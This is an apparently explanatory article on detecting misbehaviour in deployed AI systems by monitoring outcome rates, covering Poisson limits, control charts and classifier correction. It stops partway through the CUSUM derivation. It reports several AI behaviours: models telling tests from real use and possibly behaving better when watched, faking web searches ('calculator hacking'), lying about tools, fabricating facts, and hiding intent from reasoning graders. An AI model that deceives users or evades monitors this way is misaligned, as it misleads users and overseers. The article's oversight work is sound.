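# Monitoring outcome rates to detect misbehaviour in deployed AI systems

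## Watching rates instead of individual decisions

Outcome-rate monitoring means counting how often a deployed AI system's decisions lead to a particular kind of harm, and intervening when that rate departs from what it should be. The more familiar way to check a decision-maker's work is to read the decisions one at a time.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, of which 100 normally turn out harmful. A reviewer who examines one harmful decision may learn a lot about it, such as what information the system had and where it went wrong, but cannot tell whether the system has changed, because the unchanged system also produced 100 harmful decisions every day. If the count rises to 150 a day for a week, there are 1,050 harmful decisions instead of the expected 700, so something has changed, even if nobody can yet say what. The 350 beyond the expected number are excess outcomes.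 Unless the new failures look different from the old ones, reviewers can see the excess only in the total and cannot identify which 350 decisions it consists of.

The outcome rate is the number of outcomes of a defined kind divided by the number of decisions or interactions that could have produced one. Here it is 100 in 1,000,000, or one in 10,000. Dividing accounts for growth in usage, so 200 harmful decisions among 2,000,000 is still the same rate. The baseline is the rate to expect when the system behaves as intended. The operator is the organisation that runs the AI system, and it usually produces the statistics about it too. The overseer is whoever uses the rate to judge the system, whether a regulator, an auditor, or a separate team inside the operator.

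A tripwire is a limit that triggers a response when crossed, with both the limit and the response fixed in advance. An overseer might decide, for instance, that if the system makes more than 130 harmful decisions in a day, it stops taking new cases until a named engineer has investigated. An organisation that sets the limit only after seeing the results can easily talk itself out of acting. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) recommend much the same arrangement for AI agents that run supply chains or hospital schedules, with each measured signal assigned a control action chosen beforehand and a person responsible for escalation. A breach of a hard threshold narrows what the agent may do, a persistent breach returns it to a conservative policy, and if the high-risk state continues, a human has to authorise the agent's commitments.

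Practice seems to lag behind this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops with practitioners in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants were still asking whether anyone had established performance baselines. They wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and one complained that it was unclear what the plan was after an anomaly was found.

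### How far a count moves by chance

An expected count of 100 does not mean 100 every day. If harmful decisions are rare and happen independently of one another, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With an expected count of λ, the probability of seeing exactly k is

P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so its standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day strays from the average, is the square root of the mean. For a mean of 100, the standard deviation is 10, and roughly 95% of days will fall between 80 and 120 when nothing is wrong. A count of 150 is five standard deviations above the mean, and an unchanged system would reach it on about one day in half a million.

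Because of the square root, large counts are much steadier for their size than small ones. ASTM's *A Primer on the Poisson Distribution and Applications in Quality Control* gives the case of a product with an average of 4 blemishes per group of units. The standard deviation is 2, and the customary upper limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is 10. The average would have to more than double before a typical group reached that limit. With a mean of 100 the same rule gives a limit of 130, which a rise of 30% would reach. The length of the counting period has the same effect in the running example:

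| Counting period | Expected harmful decisions | Standard deviation | Count after a 50% rise | Size of the rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 4.2 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| One day | 100 | 10 | 150 | 5.0 |
| One week | 700 | 26.5 | 1,050 | 13.2 |

A 50% rise in the outcome rate is barely detectable from an hour's count and unmistakable from a week's, but by then the 350 excess outcomes have already happened.

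This all assumes that failures are independent, but real failures may well come in clusters. If each underlying fault produced four harmful decisions at once, the mean could still be 100, but the standard deviation would be 20, and chance alone would produce a day with 150 harmful decisions a few times a year. The baseline rate can also change over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT and found that rates often varied more during the life of one model than between one model and its successor, although changes to the models' standing instructions over the same period make the comparison less clear. An overseer should therefore expect a standard deviation of at least 10.

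### Reading cases, and testing before release

Case review is a slow way to detect a change in a low rate of harm. A team that reads 1,000 randomly chosen decisions a day will find, on average, one harmful decision every ten days at the baseline rate, and about one a week after the rate has risen by half. At the baseline rate, the team would need 1,000 days to see as many harmful decisions as a full count covers in one day. Rao and colleagues also note the concern that human monitors may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. Case review is still necessary, because a person or a system has to judge a decision harmful before it can be counted, and some single decisions are bad enough to justify stopping a system whatever the rate.

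Tests before release are also small. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a typical evaluation set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If one query in 10,000 leads to harm, a test of 1,000 representative queries has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Jones and colleagues partly address this by sampling many answers to each test query, which gives them a probability of misbehaviour for each query rather than a yes or no. They then extrapolate from the riskiest test queries to the even riskier ones expected in a larger deployment. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

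Test questions also differ from real ones, and models can often tell them apart. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every conventional evaluation, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be too low. Williams and colleagues instead take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and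 colleagues add that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. A system making one million decisions a day would fail this way about every ten days.

These forecasts are much better than guessing, but even a twofold error is larger than the rise from 100 to 150 that the overseer hopes to notice. The overseer can use a forecast made before release to anticipate a harm and roughly how common it will be, but has to measure the baseline once the system is in use.

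### From factory charts to AI tripwires

Factories faced this problem a century ago. Around 1920 Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, learned that repeatedly adjusting a manufacturing process to correct departures from the average could make the product more variable, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008). The company asked the physicist Walter Shewhart how to recognise the departures that did call for action. In 1924 he introduced the control chart, which plots measurements in time order with limits on either side of the average. A point outside the limits signals that someone should look for a cause.

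Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, set out the theory for a manufacturer who makes millions of the same article every year and must decide how much variation to leave to chance. He called a phenomenon controlled when past experience allows us to predict, within limits, how it will vary. By that definition, an AI system that makes about 100 harmful decisions a day, year after year, is controlled. A control chart can't determine whether that rate is acceptable.

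The word "tripwire" comes from a different literature. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed tripwires among the ways of limiting what a very capable AI could do. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, developers run tests that the system does not know about and switch it off if it oversteps a set limit. They might also set out "honey pots", temptations meant to draw an ill-disposed system into revealing itself. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) describes a tripwire as a trigger that shuts the AI down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. A tripwire of this kind can go off at a single act, whereas one set on an outcome rate lets harmful decisions through until they become more frequent, for example by rising from 100 a day to 150.

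More recently the word has also come to mean a level of dangerous capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses it in connection with if-then commitments, which are promises to take certain precautions if a model has a certain capability. One test it suggests is whether a model can walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer finds out by running a demanding test of the model's abilities, not by measuring how often things go wrong in ordinary use.

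In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026), a statistician at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applies Shewhart's thinking to language models. Xie observes that a deployed model's interactions are related, because users adapt to its earlier replies, the documents it looks up change, and its operator updates it. Xie therefore treats all the interactions as one process over time, and records each as a prompt, a response and any feedback that follows. Xie then gives each interaction a score for the property that matters. In the running example, the score could be 1 for a harmful decision and 0 for any other, so the daily count is the sum of that day's scores.

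At some unknown moment, the change point, the process that generates the scores may shift from its reference behaviour to something else. A monitoring rule keeps a running measure of the evidence for such a shift and raises an alarm the first time that measure passes a limit. In Xie's notation the alarm comes at

τ = the first t at which W_t(Z_1, …, Z_t) > b

where Z_1 to Z_t are the scores so far, W_t is the measure of evidence and b is the limit, which the overseer chooses so as to keep false alarms rare while nothing has changed. An alarm might lead the operator to recalibrate the system, fall back on a safer mode, order an audit, call in human reviewers or suspend a feature. Xie sums up the change of outlook as a move from asking "Is this answer good?" to asking "Has the system's behavior changed?"

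Two features of the proposal suit an overseer outside the operator. It works from the observable record of interactions, with the model's internal states as an optional extra. It also does not require one universal score, so a regulator worried about wrongful refusals and an auditor worried about unsafe answers can each monitor their own score. However, Xie's paper is a short position piece and reports no trial on a deployed model. It gives good reason to think that the statistical methods fit the problem, but evidence of how well they perform has to come from elsewhere. Xie's emphasis on dependence between interactions is also a reason for caution about the Poisson figures above, which assume that interactions are independent.

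### The argument in five premises

The argument for putting a tripwire on an outcome rate is that the overseer will then stop misbehaviour before it does more harm than people can tolerate. This conclusion depends on five premises.

1. The misbehaviour produces outcomes that somebody counts. In the running example, each harmful decision has to come to light and enter the daily figure.

2. The misbehaviour moves the rate of those outcomes. The count has to go from 100 to 150, or at least to a level that an unchanged system would seldom reach by chance.

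3. The overseer notices the move while the harm is still tolerable. At 150 a day, every day of delay adds 50 excess outcomes, so the premise depends both on how fast the alarm comes and on how many excess outcomes people will accept in the meantime.

4. Those under judgement do not shape the number. They include the operator, which usually compiles the statistics, and the AI system itself.

5. An alarm leads to a correct diagnosis and a response. Somebody works out why the count rose and has both the authority and the will to deal with the cause.

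## What to count, and what a rate cannot show

The first of these premises is that the misbehaviour produces outcomes that somebody counts. The running example has assumed this so far, because its 100 harmful decisions a day appear directly in the overseer's figures. A real overseer rarely sees harm directly and has to choose a recorded event as a proxy.

### Choosing the outcome

Suppose the AI system decides insurance claims, and a decision is harmful if it wrongly denies someone money they need. The overseer could count any of the following.

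| Outcome | When the overseer learns of it | What the count misses | Closeness to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed harm | Months or years later | Cases nobody investigates | It is the harm itself |
| Complaints | Days to months later | People who do not notice the error or do not bother to complain | Fairly close, though some complaints have no basis |
| Reversals on appeal | Months later | People who do not appeal | Close, because a second decision-maker disagreed with the system |
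| Refusals | At once | Nothing, if the system logs every refusal | Distant, because most refusals may be correct |
| Classifier flags | Within minutes | Harm the classifier does not recognise | Depends on the classifier's accuracy |

The counts that measure harm most directly tend to arrive late. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, call this delay a major challenge in monitoring medical AI, where the outcome of interest may be a death or a second cancer. In the running example, a rise to 150 harmful decisions a day causes 4,500 excess outcomes in 90 days. An overseer who waits three months for appeals to finish will get an accurate figure, but only after those outcomes have occurred. Banks face the same delay when customers report fraud weeks after it happens.

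An incomplete count can still be useful if the missing share stays constant. If one in five wrongly refused claimants complains, the overseer sees 20 justified complaints a day, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A 50% rise in wrongful refusals would bring 30 complaints a day. That is 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 5 for the full count, so detection is slower but still possible. But people's willingness to complain also changes. A newspaper article about the insurer could double the number of complaints overnight, and a more confusing form could halve it, even if the system decided claims exactly as before. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects, which doctors do not always report.

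Refusals are the easiest outcome to count but probably the hardest to interpret. If the system refuses 50,000 claims a day, that number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 220, so a rise in wrongful refusals from 100 to 150 a day would be too small to detect. The count will reveal a fault that changes many more decisions, such as a software update that rejects every claim from one hospital.

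A sensible compromise is to base alerts on a fast count, such as classifier flags, and check it against a slow one, such as successful appeals. If flags have stayed level for six months while successful appeals have doubled, the flags no longer track the harm, and the overseer needs a different fast count.

### Choosing the denominator

The denominator should include only decisions that could have produced the outcome. If the insurer also gives the system a million address changes a day, none of which can result in a denied claim, the rate per decision falls from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, even though 100 people a day still lose money.

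The choice of unit also matters. Williams and colleagues report misbehaviour per 100,000 assistant turns (single replies by the model). If conversations became twice as long, the rate per conversation would roughly double, even though the model would be no more likely to misbehave in any one reply. The rate per reply is therefore better for judging the model, though what people experience is easier to judge from the rate per conversation or per user.

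Two rates with different but reasonable denominators can move in opposite directions. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 refused claimants appeal and 50 of them win. The insurer then simplifies the appeal form, so that 200 appeal and 80 win. The share of appeals that succeed has fallen from 50% to 40%, while successful appeals as a share of refusals have risen from 0.5% to 0.8%, although the AI system has not changed. An overseer who fixes the denominator in advance at least avoids choosing between these figures after seeing them.

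Monitoring usually covers only part of the traffic. Williams and colleagues analysed ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, the Enterprise product, the coding agent Codex, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models, and any conversation with a file attached. Most of these exclusions have good reasons, including privacy, but misuse may be more or less common in the excluded traffic than in the rest. Suppose an overseer monitors 70% of the decisions in the running example and expects to count 70 of the 100 harmful ones each day. If harmful decisions in the other 30% rise from 30 to 80 a day, the total reaches 150 but the count stays at 70. The overseer should therefore publish the share of traffic covered alongside the rate, and arrange at least an occasional review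 of the rest.

### The classifier as an instrument

For many AI systems, the only outcome available quickly and at scale is a flag from a classifier. The classifier is a second program, often a language model, that reads each decision and marks it harmful or harmless. Even if it catches 80% of harmful decisions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones, most of its flags will be on harmless decisions, because those are so much more common.

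| Per day | Normally | After harm doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful decisions flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Harmless decisions flagged | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Total flags | about 1,080 | about 1,160 |

If harm doubles, the number of flags rises by only about 7%. A Poisson count of 1,080 has a standard deviation of 33, so the rise is 2.4 standard deviations, whereas a direct count of harm would have risen by 10 standard deviations. An increase in the false-flag rate from 0.1% to 0.108% would produce the same rise in flags.

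Medical screening tests raise the same problem. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and they gave the standard correction. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. Let ρ be the true share of harmful decisions and ρ* the share that the classifier flags. The sensitivity α is the probability that the classifier flags a harmful decision, and the specificity β is the probability that it passes a harmless one. Flags come from both kinds of decision, so

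ρ* = αρ + (1 − β)(1 − ρ)

and solving for ρ gives

ρ = (ρ* + β − 1) / (α + β − 1)

In the running example, ρ* is 0.00108, α is 0.8 and β is 0.999. The numerator is then 0.00008 and the denominator 0.799, so the formula recovers the true rate of one in 10,000.

The formula works here because the example supplies the error rates exactly. If the overseer believed that the false-flag rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected figure would be 225 harmful decisions a day. A belief of 0.11% would give minus 25. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, list these as the correction's two main weaknesses: it often produces negative estimates, and it treats the accuracy of the test as known. Rogan and Gladen also gave a variance for the case where researchers estimate the error rates from labelled examples:

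Var(ρ) = [ρ*(1 − ρ*)/n + α(1 − α)ρ²/m + β(1 − β)(1 − ρ)²/r] / (α + β − 1)²

Here n is the number of decisions monitored, and m and r are the numbers of harmful and harmless decisions in the labelled sample. When harm is rare, the last term dominates. With 10,000 labelled harmless decisions, the standard error of the corrected figure is about 400 harmful decisions a day, four times the number the overseer is trying to estimate.

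The same difficulty occurs in real applications. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is this large mainly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when a language model grades another model's answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to film recommendations, estimating specificity from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

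A tripwire needs less than this, because the overseer mainly wants to know whether the rate has changed. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, the 1,000 false flags are a steady background, and a lasting rise in flags still means a rise in harm. But error rates can depend on the model being examined. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the quality of AI judges by α + β − 1, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.09 on another's. Using a single set of error rates for both models could make the better model appear worse with high statistical confidence. Replacing the model may therefore invalidate the classifier's calibration just when the overseer most wants to compare the old and new rates.

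Having people check the flags solves much of the problem. Reviewers who read all 1,080 flags each day would confirm about 80 and discard the rest. If harm doubled, they would confirm about 160, a rise of nearly nine standard deviations. Checking every flag is a lot of work but feasible, unlike reading a million decisions.

Reviewing flags does not reveal the harm that the classifier misses, which may be most of it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate meant to fail bad conversations passed all 100 in one batch, although human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model acting as judge recorded a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of its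 114 notes about mishandled confirmations and shopping carts under brand voice. The gate also ignored the scores and reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. Zhang and colleagues generated the conversations with a program that favoured difficult cases, so the gate might do better with ordinary customers. That does not affect their statistical point that when a classifier raises no flags, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimate of zero or less, however much harm there is.

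A fall in sensitivity is especially misleading because it looks like an improvement. Williams and colleagues used graders that read the model's private reasoning to detect misbehaviour such as deliberate fabrication, and they warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent. The graders would then flag less while the misbehaviour continued. Checking a random sample of unflagged decisions would not help much in the running example, because the classifier missed only about 20 harmful decisions in the million. The overseer would do better to add known harmful cases to the stream regularly and count how many the classifier catches.

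### Mix shift and risk adjustment

The measured rate of harm can rise even when every harm is counted correctly and the system has not changed. One cause is a mix shift, which is a change in who uses the system or what they ask of it. For example, if a system wrongly refuses 5 in every 100,000 routine claims and 55 in every 100,000 complex ones, its overall rate of wrongful refusals rises when complex claims become a larger share of the total.

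| | Claims, normal mix | Harmful decisions | Claims, new mix | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900,000 | 45 | 800,000 | 40 |
| Complex | 100,000 | 55 | 200,000 | 110 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 150 |

The count has gone from 100 to 150, as it would if the system had become 50% more harmful. Risk adjustment is the usual remedy. The overseer multiplies the number of claims of each kind by the baseline rate for that kind, adds the results to get an expected count, and divides the actual count by it. With the new mix, the expected count is 150, so the ratio is 1 and there is no sign that the system has changed. If the count had reached 150 with the old mix, the ratio would have been 1.5.

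Feng and colleagues make the same distinction for medical AI, where accuracy can fall because the patients have changed or because the relation between their characteristics and the outcome has changed. They cite an algorithm that predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit. It lost accuracy during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the virus altered inputs such as patients' breathing rate and how they arrived at the hospital. When the causes of variation are known, Feng and colleagues suggest using them to predict each observation and monitoring the difference between the observed and predicted values.

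Risk adjustment can also hide harm. If the claims system began to demand more documents, and so turned routine claims into complex ones, 50 more people a day would lose money because of the system, but the adjusted ratio would stay at 1. The overseer should therefore adjust only for things the system cannot influence. Even when the mix of claims shifts for outside reasons, those 50 people still lose money, and a system that was acceptable for mostly routine claims may not be acceptable for the new mix. So it seems best to keep both figures, using the adjusted one to judge whether the system has changed and the raw one to judge whether people should keep using it.

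### When the system alters the outcome

Some AI systems change the events that an overseer would use to judge them. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of TREWS, a hospital system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. TREWS estimates how likely a patient is to develop septic shock under standard care. Doctors give antibiotics to patients with a high estimate, and when the treatment prevents shock, the warning looks like a false alarm. Statisticians call this effect of a prediction on its own outcome "performativity".

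Suppose TREWS correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of shock if untreated. Doctors treat 80 of them, and treatment halves the risk. About 16 of the treated patients and 8 of the untreated ones develop shock. That makes 24 cases rather than 40, so the system appears to have predicted far too many. If doctors come to trust it more and treat all 100, the number falls to 20, and the system appears even less accurate.

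Untreated patients are mostly those whom the system rated low-risk, and the selection changes as doctors' trust in the system changes, so counting only them can mislead. Feng and colleagues found that monitoring an overall measure such as the misclassification rate, without accounting for who received treatment, can considerably delay the detection of a real fault. They propose comparing untreated patients who have the same predicted risk. In the example, about 8 of the 20 untreated patients should develop shock. If 12 out of every 20 do over a long period, the system has started to underestimate the risk.

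This comparison is valid if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to how each patient would have fared without treatment. If the two are related, the comparison can still work as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time. Doctors examine their patients and may well treat the ones who look most ill, so the overseer may also need to account for other recorded facts about the patients. Data on untreated high-risk patients also becomes scarcer as the system improves, because doctors who trust its warnings leave few of these patients untreated.

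*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes further complications in monitoring an algorithm that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors may consult it only about difficult cases. Hospitals may also be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom the algorithm earlier rated high-risk, which helps make the prediction come true. Assigning follow-up appointments at random would remove the doctors' influence on who gets one. Random assignment might be acceptable for appointments but would be hard to defend for antibiotics against sepsis.

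### A baseline for a new model

When an operator replaces its model, the overseer loses the history used to set the baseline. The simplest substitute is the previous model's rate, and another is a forecast of the new model's rate. The most thoroughly tested forecasting method so far is Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams and colleagues used this method for their forecasts.

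OpenAI removes identifying details from old conversations, and the new model writes its own replies to them. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions, then checks each reply for the kinds already listed, and the share it flags becomes the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations so that OpenAI can compare the forecast with the observed rate.

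The tests used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 behaviours in advance. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. The researchers revised the forecasts after the model's release, once they had improved the simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

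Across all the models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7. OpenAI says errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. It also does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. An AI system making a million decisions a day could cause a new kind of harm four times a day and stay below that rate.

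Whether the forecast is a better baseline than the previous model's rate depends on the behaviour, as these figures from Williams and colleagues show.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
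| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation came closer than the old rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better overall. Many rates had barely changed between the two models, so the old rate was already a good estimate. The behaviours that matter most to an overseer are those whose rate changed substantially, and the simulation came closer for 8 of the 11 whose rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

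Calculator hacking, in which the model fakes a web search, first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. When the researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, the audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it beforehand. But the forecast of its frequency in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, and using the old rate as the forecast would have been much more accurate.

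The researchers traced the errors to two sources. The first is the simulated environment, in which tools such as web search may respond differently from the real ones. To measure its effect, they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations and compared the resulting rate with its actual rate. The second is mix shift, a change in users' requests from one model's period to the next. To measure this, they ran GPT-5.4 in the same simulation on conversations from its own period and from GPT-5.2's, and compared the two rates. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which shows how far mix shift alone could move a rate between periods.

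The environment matters even more for agents that act through tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before release. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration, but tools that would change the bank's systems return made-up responses. The simulation therefore cannot supply a baseline for harms that consist of such changes, such as a wrongly blocked card. OpenAI had some success in making simulated tool responses more realistic, using 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents. It gave the language model that imitates the tools extra information, such as the code as it stood at the time. A second model then did no better than chance at picking out the real record.

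An overseer outside the company usually lacks recent private conversations but can use public ones. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough for a rough check on the company's forecast, at least for ordinary chat.

A few weeks of data from the deployed model will give a more precise baseline than any forecast. But if the model makes 150 harmful decisions a day from the start, an overseer who adopts the early figures as the baseline will treat 150 as normal. The forecast and the previous model's rate are most useful at this point, because a large departure from both is a reason to investigate before accepting the new baseline.

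### Misbehaviour that leaves the rate unchanged

An AI system can start doing more harm without changing the outcome rate, even if the outcome is well chosen and the baseline is sound. For example, a lending AI might receive 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them from people who would not repay. It refuses 2,000 applicants, including 800 of those 1,000. After a fault, it still refuses 2,000 but picks them at random, so it turns away only about 200 of the people who would not repay. The refusal rate stays at 20%, but the number of creditworthy people refused rises from 1,200 to about 1,800.

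The lender could detect this fault from repayments, because the unpaid share of the 8,000 approved loans rises from 2.5% to 10%, but the rise may take a year to show. Successful appeals would probably reveal the fault sooner. The lender could also approve a small random sample of the applicants the system would have refused and see how many repay, which is the only direct way to count wrongful refusals.

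Monitoring the applications would not help, because they have not changed. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2021) point out in *MLDEMON* that a machine-learning system's accuracy can collapse without any detectable change in its inputs. In their monitoring method, experts therefore check some decisions even when the inputs look normal, and check more when the inputs look unusual. An expert who reviewed even a modest random sample of the lending AI's refusals would soon notice that many of them made no sense.

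Harm can also shift from one group to another. Suppose one tenth of the decisions in the running example concern people in rural areas, who suffer 10 of the 100 harmful decisions a day. People in cities suffer the other 90. After an update, the rural number rises to 40 and the urban number falls to 60. The total is still 100, but the rate for rural people has quadrupled. Counting the two groups separately would reveal this within a day, since 40 is more than nine standard deviations above the expected 10.

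Feng and colleagues likewise note in their study of hospital readmissions that an algorithm's performance can vary within subgroups without any change in the average. They point out that setting limits for each subgroup takes more data, and each additional group the overseer watches brings more false alarms. Separate counts also require someone to have thought of the group and recorded who belongs to it. If the update instead harmed people whose surnames contain an apostrophe, a table of rural and urban rates would not show it, but a reviewer reading individual complaints might well spot the pattern.

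The last case is a single catastrophic act. Suppose an AI system makes its usual 100 harmful decisions in a day, plus one that shuts down a city's water supply. The daily count is 101, a tenth of a standard deviation above normal. If the overseer weighted each decision by the damage it does, the total would jump, but only after the water had stopped. Counting smaller events that tend to come first, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, could give some warning if the system tries several times before it succeeds. If the system shows no sign of misbehaviour before the act, no outcome rate will help. Protection then has to come from limits on what the system can do, or from a tripwire that a single forbidden act sets off.

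## Detecting a change in a rate

After choosing a count and a baseline, an overseer must decide each day whether the count fits the baseline. In the simplest case, harmful decisions occur at a rate of 100 a day until an unknown change point and at a higher constant rate afterwards. The detection delay is the time from the change point to the alarm. The false-alarm interval, which statisticians call the in-control average run length, is the average time between alarms when the rate has not changed.

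Making a rule faster at detecting a change generally shortens the interval between false alarms. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how seeking speed makes a rule "trigger-happy", while too much caution lets a real change continue for a long time. To compare two rules fairly, we therefore give them the same false-alarm interval and see which has the shorter delay. How long that interval should be depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake, which the next section discusses.

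### The Shewhart chart

Shewhart's control chart compares each day's count with a limit and ignores every earlier day. With a baseline of λ₀ a day and the customary limit of three standard deviations, the alarm sounds when

X_t > λ₀ + 3√λ₀

where X_t is the count on day t, so the limit for a baseline of 100 is again 130. If a day's count exceeds the limit with probability p, and the days are independent, the average wait for an alarm is 1/p days. The Poisson distribution gives p.

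| True rate per day | Chance that a day exceeds 130 | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no change) | 0.17% | 586 days |
| 105 | 0.79% | 126 days |
| 120 | 16.9% | 5.9 days |
| 150 | 95% | 1.1 days |

(Treating the count as normally distributed would put the wait at a rate of 105 at about 156 days, because the normal curve has a thinner upper tail than the Poisson.)

The chart catches a 50% rise almost at once and would be hard to improve on for that purpose. It is poor at detecting a 5% rise, which takes it 126 days, by which time 5 extra outcomes a day have added up to 630. Bourazas explains in lecture slides on control charts that a rule that looks only at the current observation ignores useful information in recent history. For example, ten consecutive days at 115 would not set off the alarm, although their total is nearly five standard deviations above the total expected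 from an unchanged system.

### The exponentially weighted moving average

One way to use recent history is to average it, giving the latest days the most weight. S. W. Roberts proposed this chart in 1959. It tracks

z_t = w·X_t + (1 − w)·z_{t−1}, with z_0 = λ₀

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If w is 0.2, today's count contributes 20% of the average, yesterday's 16%, and the count from ten days ago about 2%. Averaging cancels much of the random variation, so the limit can sit closer to the baseline. In the long run the standard deviation of z is √(w/(2 − w)) times that of a single day. For w = 0.2 that factor is one third, which gives a standard deviation of 3.3 and a three-standard-deviation limit of 110.

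After a rise to 120, the expected value of z on day n is 120 − 20·0.8ⁿ. This is 109.8 after three days and 111.8 after four, so the chart typically signals on the third or fourth day. A rise to 105 is harder to detect, because z settles around 105 and crosses the limit of 110 only through random variation. Reducing w to 0.05 lowers the limit to 104.8, just below the new average, but the chart then reacts more slowly to larger changes. The overseer therefore has to choose w to suit a particular size of change.

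The moving average also has some inertia. If a few quiet days have lowered z to 93 when the rate jumps to 120, the expected value of z takes between four and five days to reach 110, instead of just over three.

### Page's cumulative sum

The CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, deals with both small changes and inertia. It is easiest to understand through the sequential test that Abraham Wald had developed in the 1940s. Wald's test chooses between two hypotheses, here that the rate is 100 and that it is 120, by asking how much better one of them explains the data. For a day with X harmful decisions, the ratio of the two Poisson probabilities is

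P(X | 120) / P(X | 100) = 1.2^X · e^(−20)

and its logarithm is the day's score:

Z = X·ln(1.2) − 20 = 0.1823·X − 20

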